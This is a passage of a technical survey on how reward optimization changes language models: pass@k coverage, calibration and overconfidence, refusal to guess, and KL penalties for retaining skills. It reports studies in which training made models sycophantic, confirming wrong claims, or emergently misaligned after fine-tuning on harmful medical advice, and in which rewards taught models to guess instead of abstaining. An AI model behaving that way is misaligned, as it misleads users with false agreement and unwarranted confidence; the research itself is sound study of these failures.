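In an ordinary run, Chen, Zheng and colleagues also found that the trained model solved some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. This is weaker evidence of new ability, because a base model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. It would then have a 40% chance of solving the problem in the next 256 attempts without any training. Retesting the base model would show how many of the new solutions were due to luck.

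In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) propose that primacy bias, a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first, explains why some studies find that RLVR expands what a model can solve and others find that it doesn't. They pretrained a small network to recognize images, with some classes much more common than others, and then trained it with GRPO on different mixtures of classes. Training on common classes, or on all classes equally, reduced pass@k. Training on rare classes raised pass@k at first, but it fell as the network began to forget the common ones. A network that started from random parameters, with no earlier learning to rely on, did not lose coverage.

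Language models showed a similar pattern. When trained on a mix of easy and hard problems, the model improved mostly on the easy ones. Training on hard problems did the most to extend what the model could solve, but long training on them made it forget easy ones. On this account, pass@k can rise in an unfamiliar domain because the base model has few skills there to forget. In mathematics, where the base model already solves many problems, forgetting can hide the gains.

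Nguyen et al. and Chen, Zheng et al. agree that a fall in pass@k can conceal newly solved problems. Nguyen et al. blame the harm on repeated training on problems the model can already solve, while Chen, Zheng et al. also find harm from prolonged training on problems it can't. Both could be right, since the harm from hard problems appears only with long training. Concentrating on hard problems may therefore widen the range of problems a model can solve only if developers stop in time or keep training on some easy ones.

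## Changes in calibration and willingness to abstain

When reward optimization concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, the model becomes more confident even if it isn't right more often. Few rewards discourage this. Comparing single answers can't test calibration, and a program that checks answers gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded solution.

### How researchers measure calibration

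A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. To test this, researchers need a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. The score can be answer probability (the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer), stated confidence (what the model writes when asked, such as "I am 80% sure"), or agreement among samples (the share of repeated attempts that reach the same answer). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can have well-calibrated probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, and that users see only the text.

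Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with a confidence of 0.6, of which 24 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

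A low ECE doesn't mean the confidence is useful. Suppose a model is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. If it always reports a confidence of 0.7, its ECE is zero, but a user can't tell which answers to check. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is 0.21 for this model, and would improve to 0.17 if the model reported 0.9 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones. AUROC depends only on how the confidence ranks the answers. It is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, so a score of 0.5 means the confidence is no better than chance at separating the two.

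### Sharpening and temperature

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that if simply scaling a model's probabilities up or down would lower the pretraining loss, the loss has not reached its minimum. Suppose a model's first choice is right on 70% of some yes-or-no questions, and it can't tell which ones it has wrong. If it gives its first choice a probability q, its average loss is

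−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.7. If a reward of 1 goes to each correct sampled answer, the average reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which keeps rising until q = 1. Sampling from the calibrated probabilities gives 58% accuracy, while always giving the first choice gives 70%. The reward therefore favors a model that has stopped expressing doubt, although it knows no more than before.

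Now suppose reward optimization squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, as typicality bias can do. The confidence becomes

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.845,

while the first choice is still right 70% of the time, a gap of 14.5 points. Setting the temperature to 2 removes the gap. A temperature T divides the logits by T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling. At T = 2 this takes the square roots, which restores 0.7 exactly.

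Changing the temperature can't correct every distortion. If training sharpened the answers to mathematics questions but not to history questions, a temperature of 2 would fix the mathematics answers but lower a calibrated 0.7 on a history answer to 0.60. Temperature also can't change the order of two answers. If a slightly higher reward for the wrong answer multiplies its odds by e, the probability of the right answer falls from a calibrated 0.7 to 0.46, and the wrong answer stays ahead at any temperature. If a model gives every answer a probability of 0.99, temperature can bring the average down to the model's accuracy but can't separate the doubtful answers from the rest. Raising the temperature also makes a model's stated confidence more random without making it more accurate.

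### Overconfidence in models trained on human preferences

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) studied how well models can tell whether their own answers are correct. One method asked a model whether an answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang et al., 2024) cites this work as evidence that models trained with RLHF tend to be overconfident, possibly because their output probabilities have become sharper.

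OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted confidence against accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and later training made its calibration worse. Because the first plot is of the pretrained model, SFT may have contributed to the decline. Few developers have published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

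In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Katherine Tian and colleagues found that the stated confidence of RLHF models was better calibrated than their answer probabilities. What a model writes may therefore still contain some information about its uncertainty even when its probabilities have become overconfident.

Leng and colleagues found that this training can also distort stated confidence. On a test of common sense, models trained with PPO or DPO reported mostly high confidence, while their SFT versions used a wider range. To look for a cause, the researchers copied the same answer twice and added a random confidence score to each copy, between 7 and 10 out of 10 for one and between 0 and 3 for the other. Reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the answer was the rejected one in its original pair. Preference datasets rarely include requests for a confidence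 score, so the reward models had little chance to learn when high confidence was justified.

For Llama 3 8B, this bias usually did more damage when the training prompts asked for confidence scores. Leng and colleagues trained it with PPO in two runs that used the same reward model, which had never learned to judge stated confidence. The first run, plain PPO, had no prompts asking for a score, while in the second a quarter of the single-turn prompts did. After the first run, the ECE was lower than the SFT model's in nine of 12 comparisons, although the researchers describe plain PPO as harming calibration. After the second run, it was higher than after the first in nine of 12, by as much as 0.12. For Mistral 7B, plain PPO raised the ECE slightly in most comparisons.

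### Calibration after right-or-wrong rewards

Rewarding correct answers can appear to improve calibration in the trained domain while worsening it elsewhere. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used GRPO without a KL penalty to train the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to guess. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six datasets not used in training, accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

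A model that always claimed to be 100% sure would produce these figures. Its ECE would equal its error rate, which is 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 elsewhere. The AUROC was 0.50 in both cases, so the confidence scores did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. ECE was lower on HotpotQA because the model was more accurate there, not because its confidence was more informative. However, the original model's AUROC was only 0.54, so its stated confidence already contained little information.

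Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, use positive calibration error (PCE) to separate overconfidence from the effect of higher accuracy. It counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics and got these averages on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Kind of confidence and measure | Before | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
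| Answer probability, ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Answer probability, PCE | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| Answer probability, AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, ECE | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Stated confidence, PCE | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| Stated confidence, AUROC | 0.609 | 0.532 |

The results for answer probability support the claim that GRPO made the model more overconfident, but the results for stated confidence don't. For both measures, expected calibration error (ECE) fell as accuracy rose by 11 points, but confidence became less predictive of which answers were right.

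These figures have two problems. Ma and colleagues' formula for the PCE adds up some of the terms in the ECE, so the PCE can't be larger than the ECE. The reported values suggest that they averaged over the overconfident bins alone. They also define answer probability as the product of all the token probabilities. That product would be close to zero for a long solution, yet the reported average rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. The figure is therefore probably an average per token, and 0.98 per token doesn't amount to 98% confidence that the answer is right.

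Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, avoid this second problem by measuring only relative calibration, which is whether the model finds right answers more probable than wrong answers to the same question. They use the average log-probability per token, ℓ, as the confidence score. In GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, the gradient matches that of the average, over pairs of answers, of

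(r₁ − r₂) × (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂).

Training can increase the right answer's average lead over the wrong answer while making the model rank fewer pairs correctly. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.1 in each of two pairs. If training changes the leads to 1.0 and −0.1, the average lead rises from 0.1 to 0.45, but the model now ranks only one pair correctly.

The theorem establishes only that GRPO need not improve the ranking. In practice, Wang and colleagues found that it made the ranking steadily worse as they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics without a KL penalty, although accuracy on test problems rose. They suggest that the model overfitted easy problems, which made its wrong answers more fluent as well as its right ones.

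Rewarding bad judgment doesn't always measurably affect calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt and to use words that express certainty. On 1,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions, the ECE of its answer probabilities rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, which was not a statistically significant change (p = 0.38). The training may have been too weak to test the idea, since it lasted only 750 steps and included a KL penalty with β = 0.1. The model had also corrected the planted error in two of three sample prompts before training.

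Sahoo also tried matrix scaling, which is more flexible than temperature scaling. It learns a full matrix and an offset to apply to the log-probabilities of the four options, so it can correct a general preference for option A or change which option ranks highest. Fitted on 200 questions and tested on the other 800, it reduced the ECE from 0.101 to 0.060 for the original model and from 0.107 to 0.042 for the one trained to agree. The model trained to agree ended with the lower error, which is hard to reconcile with the "collapse" in the paper's title.

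### Refusing to guess

Right-or-wrong scoring also gives a model a reason never to abstain. If an answer has a 10% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under any such scoring rule. They found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit. Their argument is mainly about benchmarks, but the usual RLVR reward follows the same rule.

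Pretrained models make up facts too, so reward optimization isn't the only cause of the problem. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to withhold these answers, but a reward that scores a refusal as an error teaches it to guess.

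Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four Qwen and Llama models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Each prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but that reply never earned a reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of word problems that had no answer before training and 8% afterward. The other three models refused at most 1% after training. Shi and colleagues compared each model just before and just after PPO, so SFT can't explain this decline, though it caused most of the similar decline that Tu and colleagues found.

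Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that another model had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number. On these, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems, far more than before any of this training, so the new data had taught it to refuse. Its accuracy was lower than after ordinary training, by 5 points on GSM8K's school problems and 7 points on a 2023 competition. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still refused only 4% of the unanswerable word problems and lost 10 points on the competition. Some of the lost accuracy may come from errors in the data, since a manual check found that about 13% of the altered problems were not properly unanswerable.

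On a set of factual questions, refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 9% to 99%, but this is limited evidence that the lesson carried over to subjects other than mathematics. None of the factual questions had an answer, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. All the tests with answerable questions were in mathematics.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, along with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. The model would get 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would then score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so the model should abstain. With a 95% chance, the average is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer. A model can do well at every threshold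 only if it can judge how likely it is to be right.

### Putting calibration into the reward

Developers can correct a reward model's bias toward confident wording. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model to favor high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. For Llama 3 8B on commonsense questions, this reduced the ECE from 0.173 with ordinary PPO to 0.121, and accuracy rose from 76.4% to 77.1%. Another version left the reward model unchanged and adjusted the reward instead. It scored each answer without its confidence statement, then increased the reward for high confidence if that score was above a running average and reduced it if the score was below. This lowered the ECE to 0.046 with similar accuracy. Both methods use a high reward-model score as a sign that the answer is right, which is less reliable on subjects the raters never covered.

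When a program can check the answer, the reward can include the Brier score. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and set the reward to

correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only if the model reports its true chance of success, and the first term rises with that chance. An answer that is right 70% of the time receives an average reward of 0.49 if the model reports a confidence of 0.7, and 0.40 if it claims to be certain.

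The obvious alternative, a logarithmic penalty, can reward deliberate mistakes. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 + ln 0.5 ≈ −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0.

Damani and colleagues compared the two rewards on HotpotQA and on mathematics. "Other domains" in the table means datasets from outside the training data.

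| Training data and reward | Accuracy, trained domain | ECE, trained domain | Accuracy, other domains | ECE, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, with Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Mathematics, SFT first, then Brier term | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

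The Brier term lowered accuracy in the trained domain by less than a point and roughly halved the ECE elsewhere. An error of 0.21 to 0.25 is still large, but it is well below the original model's 0.40 to 0.45, so calibration improved on untrained subjects. Teaching the format first, by fine-tuning on just 500 examples that included analyses of uncertainty, gave the best calibration but lowered accuracy outside mathematics by about 7 points (last row).

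Adding the Brier term to the reward improved calibration more than asking the model to analyze its uncertainty. Asking the ordinary HotpotQA model for this analysis reduced its ECE in other domains only from 0.46 to 0.39, while the model trained with the Brier term reached 0.26 even without writing an analysis.

Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy on Qwen3-8B, which averaged 56.5% on their five mathematics benchmarks with the Brier term and 60.4% with GRPO. However, the GRPO model also fell to 57.4% when it had to state its confidence, so most of the difference may come from asking for confidence rather than from the reward. The loss was clearer on LiveCodeBench v5, a programming test, where accuracy was 26.7% with the Brier term and 32.0% with GRPO.

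They attribute such losses to a conflict between gradients. In an overconfident model, reinforcing correct answers tends to raise confidence, while the calibration term pushes it down. Their proof does not account for higher accuracy also narrowing the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the conflict may be weaker than the proof implies. Their remedy, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), applies the correctness reward only to the solution tokens and a separate reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. The target for the stated confidence lies between the attempt's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the group's success rate. If six of eight attempts succeed and the outcome and success rate are weighted equally, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one.

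DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks with an ECE of 0.128, both slightly better than the Brier reward's results. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.258. They trained and tested separate models for mathematics and code, so it is not known whether DCPO's benefit extends to other subjects, as the Brier term's did.

Calibration-aware policy optimization (CAPO), proposed by Wang and colleagues, does not require the model to state its confidence. It gives more weight to pairs in which a wrong answer is nearly as probable as a right one, or more probable, and less to pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. It also excludes right answers that are very improbable under the original model, which may be lucky guesses, and wrong answers that are very probable under it, which may contain only a small slip.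 On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model had a 0.79 chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one with CAPO, compared with 0.54 with GRPO, and CAPO was at least as accurate. The model could therefore abstain on its least probable answers and make fewer errors on the rest. These tests, too, covered only mathematics.

In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ask the model whether it expects to succeed before the checker scores its answer, then double the weight of answers for which the prediction was wrong. They leave the reward and answer format unchanged. They report that, on science questions, the failure rate among answers the model expected to be right fell during training from 73.2% to 23.9% with their method and from 75.3% to 34.2% with the ordinary method. Average accuracy was 64.0% with their method and 63.0% with the ordinary one.

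The fall under ordinary training need not contradict the finding that reward optimization makes models overconfident. A model that always expects to succeed has a failure share equal to its error rate, so the share falls whenever accuracy rises, even if the model learns nothing about its own limits. The difference between the two methods is better evidence, especially because giving extra weight to random answers left the share at 33.3% on the science questions. On tool-use tasks, random weighting reduced the final share from 40.7% to 36.3%, and the full method reduced it to 33.6%. More than half of the apparent benefit on those tasks therefore did not depend on the model's predictions.

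## Penalizing distance from the earlier model

The KL penalty is the standard protection against unwanted change during reward optimization. Training code usually computes it on the current task's prompts, so it protects a skill absent from those prompts only through the parameters that the skill shares with the task.

### Estimating the divergence

Training code estimates the KL divergence from the answers that the policy has just written for the reward step. It runs the reference model on the same text and compares the probabilities that the two models give to each token. The simplest estimate, K1, is

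K1 = ln(policy/reference).

Adding it up over an answer's tokens gives the log-ratio for the whole answer, and the average over many answers is the reverse KL.

A K1 estimate from a single sample can be far from the true KL divergence. Suppose the next token is A or B, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.020, but K1 is 0.18 when the policy samples A and −0.22 when it samples B. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reduces this noise by calculating the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position, which made training more stable in its experiments.

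A more common alternative is K3. With r = reference/policy, it is

K3 = r − 1 − ln r.

In the example, K3 is 0.016 for A and 0.027 for B. It is never negative, and it has the same average as K1 because r − 1 averages to zero over the policy's own tokens.

### In the reward or in the loss

InstructGPT and other early RLHF systems subtracted K1 from the reward, while GRPO made it common to add K3 to the loss. Both estimators have the right average, but they can change the model in different ways. If k is the estimate for an answer y, the gradient of its average has two parts:

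∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k × ∇ln policy(y|x)].

The first part of the gradient is how k changes with the parameters when the answer stays fixed. Putting the estimate in the loss supplies only this part. The second part is how the parameters affect which answers the policy produces, and putting the estimate in the reward supplies only that part. Tang and Munos (2025) warned in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the first part alone is generally the wrong gradient. They also found code that left out the effect of an early token on later ones.

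In December 2025, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out the gradients for K1 and K3 and tested each by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics:

| Estimator and place | Average effect of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Lowers the reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | None, but adds noise | Unstable in several runs |
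| K3 in the reward | Lowers the reverse KL but raises a token-level forward KL | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Lowers a token-level forward KL | Stable |

Adding the K1 estimate of KL to the loss has no effect on average, because probabilities must sum to one. Using K3 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference model, because this penalty favors a lower reverse KL but a higher forward KL. For example, if the reference gives A and B 0.5 each and the policy gives A 0.9, raising A's probability slightly increases the forward KL about twice as fast as the reverse KL, so the penalty pushes A up further.

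A third estimator, K2, is half the square of K1. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that K2 gives the correct reverse-KL gradient for each token when used in the loss, although its average is not the KL divergence.

Of the two stable options, K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss on subjects outside the training data. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its scores were on average 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, and 6.21% higher on mathematics. These are relative gains, so 19.06% would turn a score of 50 into about 60. For Llama, the gain was only 3.65% on the sciences but 15.94% on mathematics. Putting either estimator in both the reward and the loss also gives the right gradient, and both versions beat K3 in the loss, so getting the gradient right seems to matter more than the choice of estimator.

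This doesn't show that the penalty prevented forgetting. Larger values of β lowered the science scores as well as the mathematics scores. Using K3 in the loss kept Qwen closer to the reference model in forward KL, even on biology questions, but gave worse results. The science tests may mainly have measured how well training on mathematics transferred, in which case a strong penalty would have limited a useful change.

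### Prompts outside the penalty

Luo and colleagues use an approximation that helps explain why a penalty on one set of prompts may not protect another. For small parameter changes δ, the KL divergence on a set of prompts is roughly

½ × (F₁δ₁² + F₂δ₂² + …),

where each F, the Fisher information, measures how strongly that parameter affects the model's answers to those prompts. Take a parameter with an F of 0.01 on chat and 4 on translation. Changing it by 0.5 adds about 0.001 to the divergence on chat and 0.5 to the divergence on translation, so a penalty measured on chat would barely resist the change. Such a parameter has little effect on the chat reward either, but Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales each parameter's updates, so it could still move a long way.

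The penalty gave inconsistent results in Luo and colleagues' five-task experiment. For the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO with a penalty on the current task raised final average accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2%. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the penalty lowered it from 44.3% to 42.3%. The smaller model also learned less with the penalty. Its accuracy right after training on each task was 48.8%, compared with 55.9% without the penalty.

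A penalty computed on the new task's data also failed to preserve other skills in supervised fine-tuning. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on financial questions, with and without a reverse-KL penalty on the training answers. Without the penalty, the model's average on five unrelated benchmarks fell from 78.0 to 23.6. With penalties of increasing strength, it fell to 23.2, 21.3 and 10.6. Ouyang and colleagues had found that raising β could not fully restore InstructGPT's reading scores.

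Chavan and colleagues had more success with subspace tuning. A weight matrix amplifies some directions of its input more than others, and subspace tuning blocks changes along the 99% it amplifies most. In this set of tests, the model averaged 81.0 on the five benchmarks before training on the financial questions and 82.3 after. It also learned the new task about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. Subspace tuning moved models only a quarter to a half as far from the original, measured by KL on general text unrelated to the task.

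These failures are compatible with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that KL on a new task predicts forgetting, because a penalty can lower KL on the new prompts while still letting the parameters change in ways that affect only other prompts.

### Why some recipes drop the penalty

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO for reasoning models, has no KL penalty. According to Shah and colleagues, its developers left the penalty out so that the model could explore more freely and training would use less memory. The penalty requires a second copy of the model, which takes 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each. Luo and colleagues write that GSPO, another successor to GRPO, also dropped the penalty to improve learning.

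The penalty is also less necessary in RLVR. In RLHF, it keeps the policy from drifting toward answers that exploit errors in the reward model, which can score unfamiliar text unpredictably. RLVR uses a program to check answers, and although the program can have flaws too, it doesn't have this problem.

At the optimum, a weak penalty barely lowers accuracy. If the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time and a correct answer gets a reward of 1, the optimal policy under a reverse-KL penalty with weight β solves it 99.96% of the time at β = 0.1, but only 23% of the time at β = 1. At the small values of β common in RLVR, any harm to learning therefore probably comes from the penalty slowing the search for new solutions.

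When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, it did best with no penalty. But the penalty helped in asynchronous training, where the policy learns from answers written by versions of itself from several updates earlier. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss each kept training stable in cases where it became unstable without a penalty.

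Dropping the penalty probably costs uncovered skills little, since in these recipes it would have covered only reasoning prompts.

### Forward and reverse KL with several good answers

Forward and reverse KL penalize lost answers differently. Suppose the reference model gives three good answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A policy that drops C and rescales the others has a reverse KL of only ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11. Its forward KL is infinite, because forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, including C, which the policy never gives.

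The optimal policies differ too. The factor exp(r/β) belongs to reverse KL. With a forward-KL penalty, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

optimum(y) = β × reference(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If A's reward is 0.5 higher than that of B and C, the results are:

| Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
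| Forward KL, β = 0.1 | 0.929 | 0.053 | 0.018 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.01 | nearly 1 | about 10⁻²² | about 3 × 10⁻²³ |
| Forward KL, β = 0.01 | 0.992 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

As β shrinks, B's probability falls exponentially under reverse KL but only roughly in proportion to β under forward KL. Forward KL therefore protects rare answers better when rewards differ. If all three answers have the same reward, both optima keep the original proportions, so neither direction makes the policy more varied. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that coverage depends mainly on the penalty strength and on the size of reward differences relative to the reference probabilities.

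Forward KL also has the practical advantage of being easy to apply to prompts outside the current task. It averages over the reference model's answers, which developers can generate once and store, and it differs only by a constant from the loss for imitating those answers. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a recipe of this kind. The model trains on collaboration tasks, and after every four of its own samples it trains on one general prompt with an answer from the initial model. Each round of training includes about 2,500 of these general prompts.

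### CoKL: applying the penalty to old prompts

In August 2026, researchers at Meituan and Nanyang Technological University compared the two directions of KL on old prompts in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They also proposed correctness-conditioned KL regularization (CoKL), which penalizes only changes in how the policy divides its probability among correct answers.

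The method starts by splitting the forward KL into three parts. Let q be the reference model's total probability of a correct answer and z the policy's. Write ref⁺ and policy⁺ for the two distributions among correct answers only, each rescaled to sum to one, and ref⁻ and policy⁻ for those among incorrect answers. For a correct answer,

reference(y) = q × ref⁺(y) and policy(y) = z × policy⁺(y),

so the logarithm of reference/policy is

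ln(q/z) + ln(ref⁺(y)/policy⁺(y)).

The reference model gives correct answers with probability q, so they contribute q ln(q/z) + q KL(ref⁺ ‖ policy⁺) to the average. The incorrect answers contribute the same expression with 1 − q and 1 − z in place of q and z. Adding the two gives

KL(reference ‖ policy) = [q ln(q/z) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − z))] + q KL(ref⁺ ‖ policy⁺) + (1 − q) KL(ref⁻ ‖ policy⁻).

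The bracket measures the change in total correctness, the next term measures changes among correct answers, and the last term measures changes among incorrect ones. CoKL keeps only the divergence over correct answers, KL(ref⁺ ‖ policy⁺).

Suppose the reference model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and is wrong 60% of the time. If training doubles both probabilities, the policy is right 80% of the time and the two answers keep their ratio of three to one. The full forward KL is 0.38 even though the policy has only improved, while CoKL is zero.

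However, CoKL is also zero if training halves both probabilities, so the exact penalty does nothing to stop a uniform loss of accuracy. The version used in training offers some protection. It makes correct answers stored from the reference model more likely and correct answers from the current policy less likely, and these effects cancel when the distributions match. If none of the policy's eight attempts at a problem is correct, only the first effect remains, which pushes accuracy back up. All eight attempts failed in 16% of groups for the smallest model and 3% for the largest.

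#### Training on mathematics, then on chat

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, first on mathematics and then on chat with a learned reward model. During the chat stage, they applied the KL penalties only to 512 stored problems from the mathematics stage. The reference model was the model at the end of the mathematics stage.

The table shows how much of its mathematics score each model kept, followed by how much it improved at chat. For mathematics, 100 is the score before chat training and 0 is the score after chat training without the KL penalty. For chat, 0 is the score before chat training and 100 is the score after chat training without the penalty.

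| Penalty on mathematics prompts | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 68 / 85 | 26 / 102 | −340 / 78 |
| Forward KL | 71 / 93 | 73 / 98 | 45 / 102 |
| Forward KL, correct answers only | 74 / 95 | 73 / 98 | 43 / 104 |
| CoKL | 72 / 101 | 75 / 101 | 46 / 104 |

A small set of old prompts prevented much of the loss, and chat performance fell little or not at all in most runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 58.6% before chat training. After chat training, it was 35.0% without KL, 41.2% with reverse KL, 52.1% with forward KL and 52.5% with CoKL.

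The scale exaggerates the failure of reverse KL at 4 billion parameters, because chat training without KL did relatively little damage there, lowering accuracy from 69.8% to 56.0%. The run with reverse KL ended at 23.6%, which is still a severe loss, but chat also improved less in this run, so training may have gone wrong. The researchers chose the penalty strengths, β = 0.001 for reverse KL and β = 1 for forward KL, using only the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Another strength might have worked better at 4 billion.

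CoKL had little advantage over ordinary forward KL in mathematics. Its accuracy was 0.4 percentage points higher for the middle model and 0.1 points lower for the largest. Its clearest gain was in chat for the smallest model, where it scored 101 compared with forward KL's 93. Most of CoKL's protection seems to come from imitating the earlier model's answers to old problems. When the researchers removed that part from the 1.7-billion-parameter run, the retention score fell from 75 to 4.

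Like replay, CoKL needs prompts from the old task, and it also needs a program that can check the answers. Training takes longer too, partly because mathematics answers are long. For the smallest model, the first training step took 323 seconds with CoKL and 205 without any penalty. The experiment tested only the skill that the stored prompts represented, so it doesn't show whether anchoring on mathematics would also protect translation or programming.

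### Choosing data for behavior worth keeping

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (*Selective Generalization*) examined how well penalizing distance from the earlier model on a small dataset protects behavior that the dataset only partly covers. Their project, part of the spring 2025 round of the AI safety research program SPAR, used supervised fine-tuning rather than reward optimization.

The first experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which normally causes emergent misalignment. The aim was for the model to learn the bad advice but behave well elsewhere, as a test of whether training can change one behavior without affecting others. The experiment used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to protect the rest of the model's behavior.

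Adding these examples to the training data did not help and slightly worsened the model's general behavior. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task. A KL penalty on the same examples and DPO with pairs of good and bad answers both gave a better trade-off. Safe LoRA, which adjusts the weight changes using the difference between a base model and its aligned version, did worse than the other methods compared.

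A commenter on the post was surprised by the gap between the KL penalty and mixing. If the 300 answers came from the original model, a KL penalty on them should act much like training on more copies of the same data. The gap may exist because imitation keeps making those answers more likely, while a KL penalty stops changing the policy once it matches the original model. The penalty can also use the original model's probabilities for every next token, which contain more information than the single token in a stored answer.

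The second experiment trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, a user asked for confirmation of a proposed answer, which was always right. The model became better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong claims, including ones about capital cities and medicine, even when it answered correctly if asked directly. To protect against this, Azarbal and colleagues used examples of an assistant correcting mistakes about capital cities.

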